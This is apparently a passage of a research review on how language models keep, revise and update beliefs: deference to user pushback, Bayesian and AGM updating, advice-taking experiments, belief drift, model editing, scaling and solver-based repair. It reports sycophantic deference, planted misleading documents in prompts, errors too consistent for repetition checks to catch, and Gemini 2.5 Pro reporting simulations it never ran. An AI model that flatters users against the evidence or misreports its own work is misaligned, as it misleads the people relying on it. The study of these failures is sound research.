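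Training may also make models more likely to agree with users. Developers commonly train chatbots on people's ratings of their answers, and people tend to like answers that agree with them. United Nations University's *How Sycophancy Shapes the Reliability of Large Language Models* lists this kind of training as a cause of deference, and the climate researchers give the same explanation. It is plausible, but the climate test compared finished models, so it can't isolate the effect of training. KhudaBukhsh says it is still unclear why some systems resist falsehoods better than others. A tendency to agree with users also can't explain why a character's name changes halfway through a story that nobody has commented on.

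### When should a model give way?

Models also shouldn't keep their answer every time a user objects. The user may know things that the model can't, such as what they meant by an ambiguous question. They may also give a reason, which the model can weigh as evidence. Even an objection without a reason is slight evidence that the answer is wrong, if users object to wrong answers more often than to right ones.

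Suppose users object to 60% of a model's wrong answers and 20% of its right ones. If the model was 90% sure of its answer, an objection should reduce its confidence to

(0.9 × 0.2) / (0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.6) = 0.75.

The model should then admit some doubt but keep its answer. If it was only 60% sure to begin with, the same calculation lowers its confidence to 33%, and on a yes-or-no question it should switch. A second objection from the same person should change very little, because someone who disagreed once will probably disagree again. Where a false belief is popular, users may object to right answers as often as to wrong ones, so an objection is not evidence either way. A model that is nearly certain about carbon dioxide therefore has no good reason to change its answer when a user says "I don't think that's right", however often the user repeats it.

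*Do Large Language Models Defend Their Beliefs Consistently?* (NeurIPS 2025) turns part of this reasoning into a test. The test allows some models to be more deferential than others, since the right level may depend on the task and on what users want. But on average, a model should not abandon its confident answers more often than its doubtful ones. A model that abandons 50% of its doubtful answers and 20% of its confident ones meets this standard. One that abandons 10% of its doubtful answers and 30% of its confident ones does not, even though, with equal numbers of each, it abandons fewer answers overall.

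The test compares only the order of the two rates, so a model that always gives way passes, as does one that never gives way, because confidence makes no difference in either case. The result also depends on how the researchers measure confidence. If they use the models' own ratings, they may find few doubtful answers to compare, as with the small Qwen models that rated nearly all their answers at 90 or above. The Arizona finding about obscure topics is at least in the right direction, since models' answers on those topics are probably less reliable.

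## Do models revise their beliefs rationally when given evidence?

A document or expert quote supplied by a user gives a model a reason to change its answer, unlike mere pushback. Researchers have found that models can change their answers too little or too much in response to such evidence, and sometimes the same model does both.

### Two standards for changing one's mind

Bayes' rule applies to beliefs that come in degrees. Its simplest form uses odds, the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false:

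odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio.

The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. Suppose a model gives a 0.70 probability that a ferry is running today, then reads a notice that is four times as likely to appear if the ferry is running. The odds should rise fourfold, from 0.70/0.30 = 2.33 to 9.33, which is a probability of 9.33/10.33, or about 0.90. Evidence with a ratio of 1 should leave the probability unchanged.

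The AGM theory, which Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson published in 1985, applies to beliefs that a person or model simply accepts or rejects. It requires a reasoner to accept the new information, keep its beliefs consistent, and give up as little as possible. Suppose a model believes that every museum in a town closes on Mondays and that the glass museum is in that town. It then learns that the glass museum is open this Monday. It should drop either the general rule or its belief about the museum's location, but not both, and keep everything else it believed about the town. The theory doesn't say which to drop, because that depends on how firmly the model held each belief.

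Bayes' rule and AGM differ most when the evidence is a complete surprise. Under Bayes' rule, a claim with a probability of exactly 0 stays at 0, because multiplying zero odds by any finite likelihood ratio gives zero. AGM requires the reasoner to accept the claim anyway.

### Do larger models update more coherently?

Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, tested whether a model's changes of belief fit its own likelihoods. In one example, they compared the probabilities of "William Shakespeare" and "Jane Austen" after the words "My favourite author is". They measured them again after adding the sentence "I prefer reading social observers." Separately, they measured how probable that sentence was after the speaker had named each author. For two options c₁ and c₂ and evidence x, this gives

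expected update = log [P(x | c₁) / P(x | c₂)]

observed update = log [P(c₁ | x) / P(c₂ | x)] − log [P(c₁) / P(c₂)].

Bayes' rule requires the two to be equal. The Bayesian Coherence Coefficient (BCC) is the correlation between them across 6,460 combinations of options, evidence and earlier conversation.

The BCC was positive for every model and rose with model size. For example, it was 0.658 for a Llama model with 1 billion parameters and 0.739 for one with 8 billion. Across all the models, its correlation with the logarithm of the parameter count was 0.906.

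A high correlation doesn't mean that the updates were the right size, since a model that always moved half as far as it should would still have a correlation of 1. The slope of observed against expected updates was below 0.5 for the largest model in each of the five families, whereas Bayes' rule requires a slope of 1. So the models seemed to move too little. Measurement noise in the expected updates could explain part of this, because it lowers the slope even for a model that updates perfectly. Imran and colleagues suspect that the low probability of their evidence sentences contributed.

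They tested only base models with fewer than 15 billion parameters, and a guess about a speaker's favorite author is closer to text prediction than to a belief about the world. Fluri and colleagues had found no improvement in Bayesian consistency from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. *BayesBench* (Samanta, 2026) found a more limited benefit from scale in seven models with 3 to 70 billion parameters. Larger models were better at inferring a hidden cause from accumulating evidence, but they didn't reliably use that inference to improve their predictions.

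### Advice for and against

Chat models can also revise their beliefs too much, and the size of the revision depends on whether the evidence supports or contradicts their initial answer. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, asked Gemma 3 12B to choose between two latitudes for a city and recorded the token probability of its choice. They then told the model what another language model had answered and how often that adviser was right, from 50% to 100% of the time. The adviser agreed, disagreed or gave no opinion. It was fictional, so the researchers could freely set its answer and stated accuracy.

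They also varied whether the model could see its own first answer. In half of the conditions the second prompt included that answer, and in the other half it showed "xx" instead. Hiding the answer lets researchers know a model's initial confidence without the model having any record of its choice, which is impossible with people because they remember what they chose.

When the adviser disagreed, Gemma changed its answer 85.0% of the time if it couldn't see its first answer and 39.2% of the time if it could. Seeing its first answer also inflated its confidence. When the adviser gave no opinion, Gemma's final confidence was 21 percentage points above the ideal if the answer was visible and almost exactly ideal if it was hidden.

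The ideal comes from Bayes' rule. Suppose the model is 80% sure and an adviser with 70% accuracy disagrees. The odds should fall from 4 to 4 × 0.3/0.7 = 1.71, a confidence of 63%, so the model should keep its answer. In general, it should switch only if it was less confident than the adviser is accurate. With its first answer hidden, Gemma switched far too readily:

| Accuracy of the adviser who disagrees | An ideal observer switches if its confidence is below | Gemma usually switched if its confidence was below |
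|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 77% |
| 60% | 60% | 92% |
| 70% | 70% | 96% |

Gemma usually changed an answer it had held with 70% confidence when an adviser with 50% accuracy disagreed, even though 50% accuracy on a two-way question is no better than chance.

Across all levels of accuracy, opposing advice moved Gemma's confidence 2.58 times as far as it should have, while supporting advice moved it 1.095 times as far. Cases in which the ideal change is tiny can inflate such ratios, but Gemma's final confidence also showed an overreaction to opposing advice. With the answer hidden, it was 30 points too low on average after such advice. With the answer visible, the ratio for opposing advice was still 2.0 after Kumaran and colleagues subtracted the boost from seeing the answer. The boost and the overreaction partly cancelled out, leaving confidence about 9 points too high.

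In a simpler task, where the model picked the even number out of two, the researchers sometimes replaced the right answer with the wrong one. Gemma abandoned the planted answer 74.5% of the time and its own answer 8.8% of the time, so it wasn't just copying the answer it could see. GPT-4o showed both biases too. OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model, was more likely to stick to an answer it could see, but its token probabilities weren't available for the comparison with Bayes' rule.

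### What reasoning and code change

The models in these tests either answered immediately or date from 2025 or earlier. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) tests newer models and gives them time to reason. Its test, ProteinWorld, is a set of invented worlds in which a model has to identify a protein from experiments. The prompt lists eight classes of protein, the initial probability of each, and the probabilities that govern every experimental result. After each experiment, the model states a new probability for each class. A program applies Bayes' rule to the same results for comparison.

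Without reasoning, every model soon drifted far from the correct probabilities. By the end, the models gave the true class a probability more than 30 percentage points lower than a program that followed Bayes' rule and chose its own experiments did. With reasoning, the newer models came close to the correct probabilities, and Gemma 4 31B matched the program throughout. Most of the remaining errors were arithmetic mistakes.

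A harder version had no exact formula, so the probabilities had to come from simulation. Gemini 2.5 Pro identified the need for simulation, but without a way to run code it sometimes reported results from simulations it had never run. With access to Python, it wrote a working simulation and performed about as well as the program.

ProteinWorld supplies every probability, so success shows that a model can calculate with Bayes' rule, but not that it can judge how strong a piece of evidence is. A game of twenty questions came closer to testing that judgment by comparing the model's belief updates with its own estimates of how likely each answer was for each animal. Reasoning helped again, and Gemma 4 31B stayed mostly consistent with its own estimates for up to ten questions.

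When Filbry and colleagues asked for related forecasts in separate conversations, the answers violated the laws of probability in more than half of the cases for almost every model and rule. When they asked within a single conversation, violations fell to 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one case in 30 for Gemma 4 31B. A model that updates well within a conversation may therefore start the next one from a different belief.

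*LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian* (Chen, Jörke et al., 2026) compared several ways for models to incorporate evidence. Rules of thumb that the model had learned often produced better results on the task than nearly Bayesian methods did. Chen and colleagues conclude that the models' underlying probabilities were wrong, in which case applying Bayes' rule exactly preserves the error.

For example, suppose a model reads two news reports about the ferry and treats each as independent evidence with a likelihood ratio of 4. Its probability should rise from 0.70 to 0.97. But if both reports copied the same notice, the second adds no evidence and the right answer is 0.90. A model that discounted the second report somewhat would contradict its own stated likelihoods but get closer to the right answer.

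### Does the order of the evidence matter?

The order in which evidence arrives shouldn't affect the final belief if the order itself carries no information. When pieces of evidence are independent, their likelihood ratios multiply, so ratios of 4 and 0.5 give 2 in either order. Order also shouldn't matter when pieces of evidence overlap. For example, the second report about the ferry adds little, whichever report the model reads first.

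Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, tested this with real biological data. Models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, judged a hypothesis, such as that a drug increases a gene's activity in a line of cancer cells, while seeing up to 16 results from related experiments one at a time. The order of the results affected the models' beliefs.

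The models also updated too much. Igoe and colleagues compared the size of each update with the actual change in the odds that the hypothesis was true. On the log-odds scale, a slope of 1 means updates are the right size on average, and a slope of 0.5 means they are twice as large as they should be. The models' slopes were below 1. The models gave too much weight to summaries of activity across all genes, which bear only indirectly on the hypothesis, and too little to results from other drugs that work in the same way.

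The models' final probabilities were hardly better than always answering 0.5, although Claude Opus 5 ranked a true hypothesis above a false one about 75% of the time. The probabilities were mostly too low. This is partly excusable, because the models didn't know that half of the hypotheses were true by design, and a biologist might reasonably expect most drugs to have no effect on most genes. The comparison of updates avoids this problem, since it doesn't depend on the starting belief.

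### Beliefs that drift predictably

A rational reasoner can expect to change its mind but can't predict in which direction. If it expected tomorrow's evidence to raise its confidence on average, it should raise its confidence today. Mathematicians call this the martingale property:

average future belief = current belief.

In the ferry example, suppose the notice appears with probability 0.8 if the ferry is running and 0.2 if it isn't. The overall probability of seeing the notice is then 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.62. The model's belief that the ferry is running should rise from 0.7 to 0.903 if the notice appears and fall to 0.368 if it doesn't. The average of these two values, weighted by their probabilities, is 0.62 × 0.903 + 0.38 × 0.368 = 0.70, which equals the initial belief.

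He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, turned this into a test that needs no answer key. They had a second model read the reasoning of six models on forecasts, moral and political opinions, and reviews of scientific papers, and rate the belief expressed at each step. They then fitted a line to the changes:

change in belief = M × earlier belief + constant.

For a rational reasoner, M is 0. A positive M means that high beliefs tend to rise further and low ones to fall further, which He and colleagues call entrenchment. M was positive in 51 of 54 setups that used step-by-step reasoning. It averaged 0.037 for forecasts and 0.103 for opinions. If M is 0.1, a model that starts at 0.9 moves up by 0.08 more per step than one that starts at 0.1. On forecasts, setups with an M further from zero also tended to be less accurate.

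Part of this drift may reflect how models write. If a model has already settled on an answer but states it cautiously at first and firmly at the end, a reader who rates each step will see growing confidence.

Models can also overreact to evidence. In *LLM Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty in Biochemical Domains*, Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026) had five leading models choose batches of laboratory experiments, such as combinations of chemicals and temperatures, and learn the results after each batch. All five overreacted on every dataset where beliefs could be measured, most of all after the first results.

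Akke and colleagues also corrected M for measurement noise, which pushes the score below zero even for a perfectly rational model. Suppose a model's belief stays at 0.7, but the judge first misreads it as 0.8 and then reads it correctly. The belief seems to fall from a high value, which looks like overreaction. They still found overreaction after the correction. The same noise can't explain He's positive scores, since it would have lowered them.

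The two findings are compatible because the models in He's tests mostly reasoned over material they already had, while the laboratory models received new measurements. A model could become more confident in a view by reasoning without new evidence, then abandon that view at the first new data point.

In *From Drift to Coherence*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested the martingale property without outside evidence. They asked Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 3 7B to answer a multiple-choice question many times in a row, with each answer added to the context. A model's own answers contain no new evidence about the world, so its probabilities, averaged over many runs, should be the same at the tenth answer as at the first. Llama's average probabilities drifted over roughly the first five answers and then settled.

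The early drift may reflect the unusual request more than the model's beliefs. On one set of commonsense questions, Llama got 78% right when asked normally but 50% when told to produce a sequence of answers. Putting five of its normal answers at the start of the sequence restored accuracy to 78% and greatly reduced the drift. Kim and colleagues also reduced the drift by training the models to make their early probabilities match their later ones.

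Stability didn't guarantee that confidence matched accuracy. With the five normal answers added, the average gap between the two on those questions was 0.197, worse than the 0.107 for a single direct question. With both the added answers and training, the gap was 0.067.

### Exceptions and edited facts

New information can give a reason to withdraw a conclusion without contradicting anything. Suppose a model is told that Anna has an exam, and that if she has an exam, she will study in the library. It concludes that she will. Then it is told that if the library is open, she will study there. Most people given this additional sentence become less sure that Anna will study in the library, because the sentence suggests that the library might be closed.

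*Belief Revision* (Wilie, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2024) introduces a test called Belief-R, which includes cases like this and cases where the extra sentence gives no reason for doubt, such as "if Anna has an essay to write, she will study in the library". It tested about 30 models, which generally struggled. Models that were good at withdrawing conclusions often withdrew ones they should have kept.

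In formal logic, however, the conclusion about the library still follows, because the new sentence doesn't remove either original premise. AGM requires no revision either, because nothing conflicts. A model that keeps its conclusion is wrong only if it should read "if she has an exam, she will study in the library" as a rule with exceptions. People usually mean such sentences that way, but the score partly measures whether a model shares this reading.

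Developers can also change a belief directly, by editing a model's weights. AGM suggests that an edit should change the beliefs that depend on the edited fact and leave the others unchanged, as in the earlier example of the viper's brain and venom. But it is often unclear which beliefs depend on it. For example, if an edit makes a model say that Steve Jobs worked for Microsoft, whether it should still say that he founded Apple depends on what else it believes about his career.

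Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024) argue in *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* that tests of editing need a right answer for facts related to the edited one, and often there isn't one. To get around this, they trained a small model on artificial text based on Wikidata, so they could calculate what a Bayesian reasoner with the same data would believe after each change. The edits carried over poorly to related facts, and the edited model's probabilities differed consistently from the Bayesian ones.

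### When should a model ignore the evidence?

Text in a prompt may be mistaken, or someone may have planted it to mislead the model. Bayes' rule handles this through the likelihood ratio, because the evidence is that the document makes a claim, not that the claim is true. Suppose an honest document would report that the ferry is running with probability 0.9 if it is and 0.1 if it isn't, a ratio of 9. If there is a 50% chance that someone planted the document and would have written the same thing regardless, the ratio falls to

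(0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 1) / (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 1) = 1.73.

Suppose a model is 70% sure of a claim and reads a document that would justify 95% confidence if it were genuine. If the document may have been planted, the model should raise its confidence less, for example to 80%. If the document was certainly planted, it is equally likely to appear whether the claim is true or false (a likelihood ratio of 1), and the model should ignore it. The original AGM theory of belief revision doesn't allow this discounting, because it requires the reasoner to accept any new information. One fix is to treat the fact that the document makes the claim as the new information, which the reasoner can accept without accepting the claim itself.

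This complicates any test that uses invented evidence. A model that discounted advice from Kumaran's fictitious adviser would have been right to do so, but the test would have scored this as a failure to update. Distrust can't explain Gemma's main error, however, which was giving too much weight to the adviser when it disagreed. Models can also rely too much on false context, as in Xu and colleagues' experiment with misleading text.

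### Training on Bayesian updates

Developers can train models to copy a program that follows Bayes' rule. *Bayesian Fine-Tuning Yields Language Models That Are as Bayesian as Their Beliefs* (Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, 2026) studies two versions of Gemma 2 9B trained to recommend flights. In each of five rounds, the model picks one of three flights for a user, then sees which one the user preferred. It must work out how much the user cares about price, duration, stops and departure time. One version trained on the user's actual choices, and the other on the recommendations of an ideal Bayesian assistant, which sometimes guesses wrong.

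The version trained to copy the Bayesian agreed with the Bayesian's recommendations 84% of the time, compared with 69% for the version trained on the right answers. The original model's agreement was close to the 33% expected from guessing. A likely reason copying worked better is that the user's choice depends on preferences that the earlier rounds haven't yet revealed, so a model can't learn to predict it from the evidence. The Bayesian's recommendation depends only on evidence the model has also seen.

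The training seems to have changed the model's internal estimates as well as its final answers. Tsvilodub and colleagues could read an estimate of the user's preferences from the model's internal activity in the middle and later layers, and this estimate was closer to the Bayesian's in the Bayesian-trained version. Transferring these internal beliefs to the other version improved its recommendations, though not to the same level. Altering the beliefs inside the Bayesian-trained version only partly changed its recommendations, and no single layer or token accounted for the whole effect.

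Shuffling the earlier rounds made no significant difference to either version's accuracy, though individual recommendations could have changed. Accuracy here measures agreement with the program that supplied the training answers, on flights described by the same four features, so we can infer little from it about how either version uses other kinds of evidence.

Igoe and colleagues tested how well such gains transfer to new areas, using a model trained on the outcomes of biological hypotheses instead of a Bayesian's answers. After training on all three areas of biology, its probabilities were much better than those of Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. When they trained it on two areas and tested it on the third, it kept 26% to 70% of that performance, depending on the area. Its probabilities were still about the right size, but it lacked the knowledge to distinguish likely hypotheses from unlikely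 ones in the new area.

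## Are larger, instruction-tuned and reasoning models more consistent?

Newer models usually do better on consistency tests than older ones, but they also tend to be larger, more heavily tuned and better at reasoning, so it is hard to tell which change is responsible. The best evidence about each change comes from comparing models within a family, where little else varies.

### Size

Larger models know more, which by itself makes their answers more consistent. A model that answers 95% of questions correctly in each of two wordings can give conflicting answers to at most 10% of them. A test of whether size improves consistency beyond this effect has to remove the advantage of knowing the answer.

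In *Assessing the Belief Consistency of Large Language Models on the Logical Conversation Process*, Tsujimura, Rikters and colleagues (2026) compared a model's belief before and after the context grew longer, using multiple-choice questions on which every option is correct. For example, a model might be asked to name a Norwegian city, with Oslo, Bergen, Trondheim and Stavanger as the options. If it favors Oslo at first and Bergen after some further text that gives no reason to switch, it can't be correcting a mistake, because Oslo was already a correct answer.

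Continued training on code and mathematics made models more consistent on this test, but size alone did not. The models with that training also made more logical failures. Tsujimura and colleagues conclude that consistent beliefs and surface consistency don't necessarily occur together. A possible explanation is that code and mathematical writing often set a value in one line and reuse it in later lines. Training on such text could teach a model to reuse its earlier choice without making each step of its argument valid.

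An older test that also allowed several right answers found the opposite for size. *Self-Consistency of Large Language Models under Ambiguity* (2023) asked OpenAI's models to continue number sequences that fit more than one rule. For instance, 1, 2, 4 continues with 8 if the numbers double, or 7 if the gaps grow by one. Consistency across contexts rose rapidly from the smaller, weaker models to the larger, more capable ones. But OpenAI changed much more than size between those models, so size may not be the cause.

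### Errors that survive scaling

In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) found that errors that varied across repeated samples fell sharply as models grew, while errors repeated in every sample stayed about level or rose slightly. They tested Qwen2.5 models with 3 to 72 billion parameters and Llama models with 1 to 70 billion on trivia and science questions. For each question, they took the model's most likely answer and sampled 15 more at a temperature of 0.5. They counted a wrong answer as a self-consistent error if all 16 answers meant the same thing, and as an inconsistent error if the samples varied.

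Cicek and colleagues' test of ChatGPT fits this pattern. They asked about each hypothesis ten times. GPT-5 mini gave mixed answers on fewer hypotheses than GPT-3.5, but the two models were wrong all ten times on the same share of hypotheses.

This is why a more consistent model can be harder to catch out. Here is an invented example with 100 questions:

| | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
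| Right every time | 60 | 82 |
| Wrong, with varying answers | 30 | 8 |
| Wrong in the same way every time | 10 | 10 |
| Share of errors that repeating the question can expose | 75% | 44% |

The larger model is better by every ordinary measure. Even its stable answers are slightly more likely to be right (82 of 92, compared with 60 of 70). This agrees with Wu and colleagues' finding that answers that stay the same across contexts are more likely to be correct. But someone who looks for mistakes by repeating questions will miss more than half of the larger model's errors, compared with only a quarter of the smaller model's.

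Other error-detection methods also do worse on self-consistent errors. The table gives results for Llama 3.1 8B on science questions. The scores again measure how well each method ranks right answers above wrong ones, and guessing would score 0.5.

| Method | Inconsistent errors | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Variation in meaning among samples | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| Token probability of the answer | 0.82 | 0.63 |
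| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| Classifier trained on the model's internal activity | 0.92 | 0.79 |
| The same, plus a classifier on a second model's activity | 0.94 | 0.87 |

The failure in the first row is almost guaranteed, because Tan and colleagues selected these errors for their lack of variation. The next three rows are more informative, and suggest that a model's probabilities and internal activity are only weak signs of its stable errors.

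The second model helps because different models tend to make different self-consistent errors. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5 14B made a self-consistent error. This low overlap also helps to rule out wrong answer keys as the explanation for the whole result. If a key is wrong, a model that always gives the true answer will appear to make a self-consistent error, and no increase in size will remove it. But a wrong key should usually produce the same apparent error in both models. Tan and colleagues suggest that common misconceptions in the training text may be to blame, though two models would probably share many of those as well, unless the larger one's size helped it avoid them.

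### Instruction tuning

*Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert et al., 2024) compared 32 models from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families, all released in 2023 or earlier. They included nine pairs of a LLaMA-2 or BLOOM base model and its tuned version, which helps to separate the effects of tuning and size. The questions covered addition, anagrams, geography, science and reformatting information, and each came in 15 natural phrasings.

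Prompting stability averages the probability that a right answer stays right under another phrasing and the probability that a reply that isn't right stays that way. The average is scaled so that 100 means phrasing never affects whether a reply is right, and 0 means that knowing one result doesn't help predict the next. Both larger size and tuning improved stability, but on some tasks results still varied with phrasing in parts of the difficulty range, both easy and hard. Two different wrong answers count as stable, so the score measures consistent success and failure more than consistent belief.

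Tuning also changed how the models failed. The base models often produced text that didn't answer the question, where the tuned models often gave plausible wrong answers instead. People who checked the outputs often accepted wrong answers as right, except on easy additions and a wider range of anagrams. Zhou and colleagues note that developers had usually penalized hedging during tuning, which may be why the tuned models rarely declined to answer.

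Instruction-tuned models may therefore look more stable partly because they answer the question more often. A base model that treats one phrasing as a question and another as the start of a worksheet will look unstable, whatever it has learned about the subject. The scoring method could add to the effect, as Hua and colleagues found in 2025 with newer models. Zhou and colleagues scored about 4.2 million answers with pattern-matching rules, though they report that the rules were very accurate.

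A comparison that leaves out such non-answers found no benefit from tuning. *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits* tested whether models accept what follows from their own answers. For example, a model that agrees that birds have wings and that a blackbird is a bird should agree that blackbirds have wings. The test counts only cases where the model said "yes" to both premises. Mistral 7B and its instruction-tuned version were equally accurate and equally coherent. Larger Mistral models were somewhat more coherent, but there was no clear trend with size across all the developers' models.

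The same work reports that tuned models were more consistent in choosing helpful and harmless actions. It measures consistency by how little a model's score varies from one sample of questions to another. Tuning also raised the scores, and a percentage varies less as it approaches 100, so part of the gain in consistency follows from the higher scores alone.

This result doesn't support the idea that tuning makes a model's beliefs more coherent, as Hofweber and colleagues' argument about truthfulness implies it should. However, the result comes from only one pair of models with 7 billion parameters, so it can't settle the question.

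### Reasoning

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, split a model's error into a systematic part and a random part:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias measures how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance measures how much individual answers scatter around that average. Take a yes-or-no question that a model gets right with probability q, and score each answer 1 if it is right and 0 if not. The average squared error is 1 − q, which splits into (1 − q)² for bias and q(1 − q) for variance. Now compare two invented models that each answer ten questions many times and are wrong 20% of the time overall:

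| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Pattern of errors | always wrong on two questions, always right on eight | wrong in 20% of runs on every question |
| Systematic part | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| Random part | 0 | 0.16 |
| Random share of the error | 0% | 80% |

Hägele and colleagues call the last figure error-incoherence. "Random share" is a clearer name here, because the figure has nothing to do with the laws of probability. They used the squared version for coding tasks, where each test of the program passes or fails, and a version based on log-probabilities for multiple-choice questions. They sampled answers from Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, taking at least 30 samples per question in most tests.

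The random share rose with the length of the reasoning. On its own, this could just reflect difficulty, since models reason for longer about harder questions, so the study also split the runs on each question at the median length. On graduate-level science questions, the longer half had a clearly larger random share than the shorter half, although accuracy was about the same in both. The same was true of coding tasks when the runs were split by the number of actions the model took.

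A likely mechanism is that each sampled step can send the reasoning in a different direction, and the deviations accumulate unless something corrects them. This fits Smolin and Wilder's finding that a model's stated probabilities depend heavily on which line of reasoning it has written. But the experiment doesn't show that length itself causes the inconsistency, since a run may also become long because it started badly.

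When Hägele and colleagues raised the models' reasoning budgets, accuracy improved and the random share of their errors fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4. They suspect that a larger budget gives a model more chance to backtrack and fix its mistakes. This drop in the random share was much smaller than its rise from naturally short runs to naturally long ones.

Averaging several answers reduced the random part of the error more reliably. With o4-mini, variance was inversely proportional to the number of answers averaged, and bias did not change. If Model B averaged four answers to each question, its error would fall from 0.20 to 0.08, while Model A's would stay at 0.20. Averaging doesn't help much with actions that can't be undone, such as sending a payment.

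A single run can also miss this kind of failure. *Beyond accuracy* tested 12 models as medical assessment tools, running each one three times. Several models were flawless whenever they finished the task but failed entirely on another run.

The effect of model size also depends on question difficulty. As Qwen3 models grew to 32 billion parameters, the random share of their errors fell on easy general-knowledge questions but stayed level or rose on the hardest ones, though that trend was noisy. The result for easy questions matches Tan and colleagues' finding that a larger model's remaining mistakes are mostly systematic. As small transformers trained to copy the steps of an optimization program grew, their bias fell much faster than their variance, which is closer to the Qwen3 result on hard questions.

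A rising random share doesn't necessarily mean that a model is worse. A small model that always fails a hard yes-or-no question has a random share of zero on it. A larger model that gets it right 30% of the time has a random share of 30%, but it is the better model. Improved accuracy can't explain the result for reasoning length, however, because accuracy barely differed between short and long runs.

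Reasoning has also had mixed effects on other kinds of consistency. It raised GPT-5.4-mini's score on CRTBench but not GPT-5.4's. In the guessing games of Luo and colleagues, it reduced DeepSeek-V3.1's contradictions but made its secret number less stable.

### The direction of each effect

The table covers these studies and earlier ones that compared models of different sizes, or models with and without reasoning. "More" means more consistent, and a dash means the study didn't make that comparison.

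| Kind of consistency | Larger model | Instruction tuning | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same answer when repeated, easier questions | more | — | — |
| Same answer when repeated, hardest questions | mixed | — | mixed |
| Same result when reworded | more | more | — |
| Right answers to logically equivalent questions | more or unchanged | — | more or unchanged |
| Accepting what follows from accepted premises | weakly more | unchanged | — |
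| Keeping a belief as the context grows | unchanged | — | — |
| Same fact in every language | slightly more | — | — |
| Updating in line with Bayes' rule | mostly more | — | more |
| Avoiding contradictions in a guessing game | — | — | more |
| Keeping an unstated choice | — | — | mixed |

The best-controlled entries for reasoning compare a single model with a setting turned up or down, as with CRTBench. The comparison of short and long runs is weaker because nobody assigned the lengths. The entry for tuning and rewording rests partly on matched pairs, but one pair isn't an exact match because Zhou and colleagues ran the largest tuned BLOOM model in a compressed form and its base version through an outside service.

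Most of the size comparisons are partly confounded. The two smallest Llama models that Tan and colleagues tested came from a different release than the two largest, so their Qwen2.5 series is better evidence. In the first LLaMA family, the two larger models were also trained on 40% more text than the two smaller ones. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4-mini may differ in more than size, and their CRTBench scores were almost equal when both used reasoning. Comparisons across developers are the hardest to interpret because size, data, tuning and reasoning all vary together. These include Smolin and Wilder's finding that more capable models give more predictable answers.

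## Can models be made consistent, and does that make them more truthful?

A contradiction shows that at least one answer is wrong, but not which one. Any method for making a model consistent therefore needs a way to select which answers to change. Some methods revise answers after they are generated, while others train the model to give consistent answers. Whether the model also becomes more truthful depends largely on how the answers to change are selected.

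### Repairing answers with a solver

In *BeliefBank*, Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues (2021) kept a model's yes-or-no answers in a separate memory and let a program correct them. Each answer has a weight, based on the model's confidence in it. Each logical link between claims, such as "if X is a bird, X has wings", also has a weight. A program called a MaxSAT solver looks for the set of answers with the lowest cost:

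cost = weights of the flipped answers + weights of the links that remain broken.

Suppose a model says yes to "A bat is a mammal" (weight 0.8), "A bat is a bird" (0.6) and "A bat produces milk" (0.7). There are two links, each with a weight of 1: a mammal is not a bird, and an animal that produces milk is a mammal. The table shows four of the solver's eight options:

| Answers flipped to "no" | Cost of flips | Cost of broken links | Total |
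|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Bird | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Mammal | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.8 |
| Mammal and milk | 1.5 | 0 | 1.5 |

The cheapest option is to reject the claim that a bat is a bird, which is false.

The solver can also reject a true claim. In another version of the example, "A bat lays eggs" replaces the claim about milk, and the model accepts it with a weight of 0.6. A new link, "a mammal doesn't lay eggs", has a weight of 0.9 because the platypus is an exception. Rejecting both false claims would give up a total weight of 1.2, while rejecting "A bat is a mammal" gives up only 0.8. The solver therefore rejects the true claim, even though the model was more confident in it than in either false one, and keeps the claims that a bat is a bird and that it lays eggs. The model's answers are now consistent, but it has gone from one right answer out of three to none.

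Kassner and colleagues found a real case of this, in which the solver reversed their model's correct answer that a rat is not a cat. Rats catch mice and have tails, and several weak links from such traits to being a cat together outweighed a strong link against it.

They tested the system on 12,525 claims about 85 animals and plants. They also tried adding three of the model's earlier answers to the prompt before each new question. For example, the model wrongly said that swallows have gills, but not when the prompt included its earlier answer that a swallow is not a fish. The accuracy score below, F1, combines the share of accepted claims that were true with the share of true claims that the model accepted. Consistency is the share of links that the model's answers satisfied, counting only links whose condition the model accepted.

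| | Accuracy (F1) | Consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 69.3 | 72.5 |
| Random reminders about the same animal or plant | 77.8 | 72.3 |
| Reminders chosen for relevance | 79.5 | 81.0 |
| Solver | 85.8 | 96.0 |

Combining the solver with relevant reminders raised accuracy slightly further, to 86.6. Random reminders raised accuracy by 8.5 points but did not improve consistency.

Two features of the experiment favored the solver. First, the model's usual mistake was accepting false claims, which links such as "a bird is not a fish" are well suited to catching. It accepted about 98% of the true claims, but only about 54% of the claims it accepted were true, and the false ones included "a poodle is a bathroom." Second, the researchers also used the links to build the answer key, labeling some claims by hand and deriving the others from them. The gain in accuracy therefore partly reflects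 knowledge that people put into the links.

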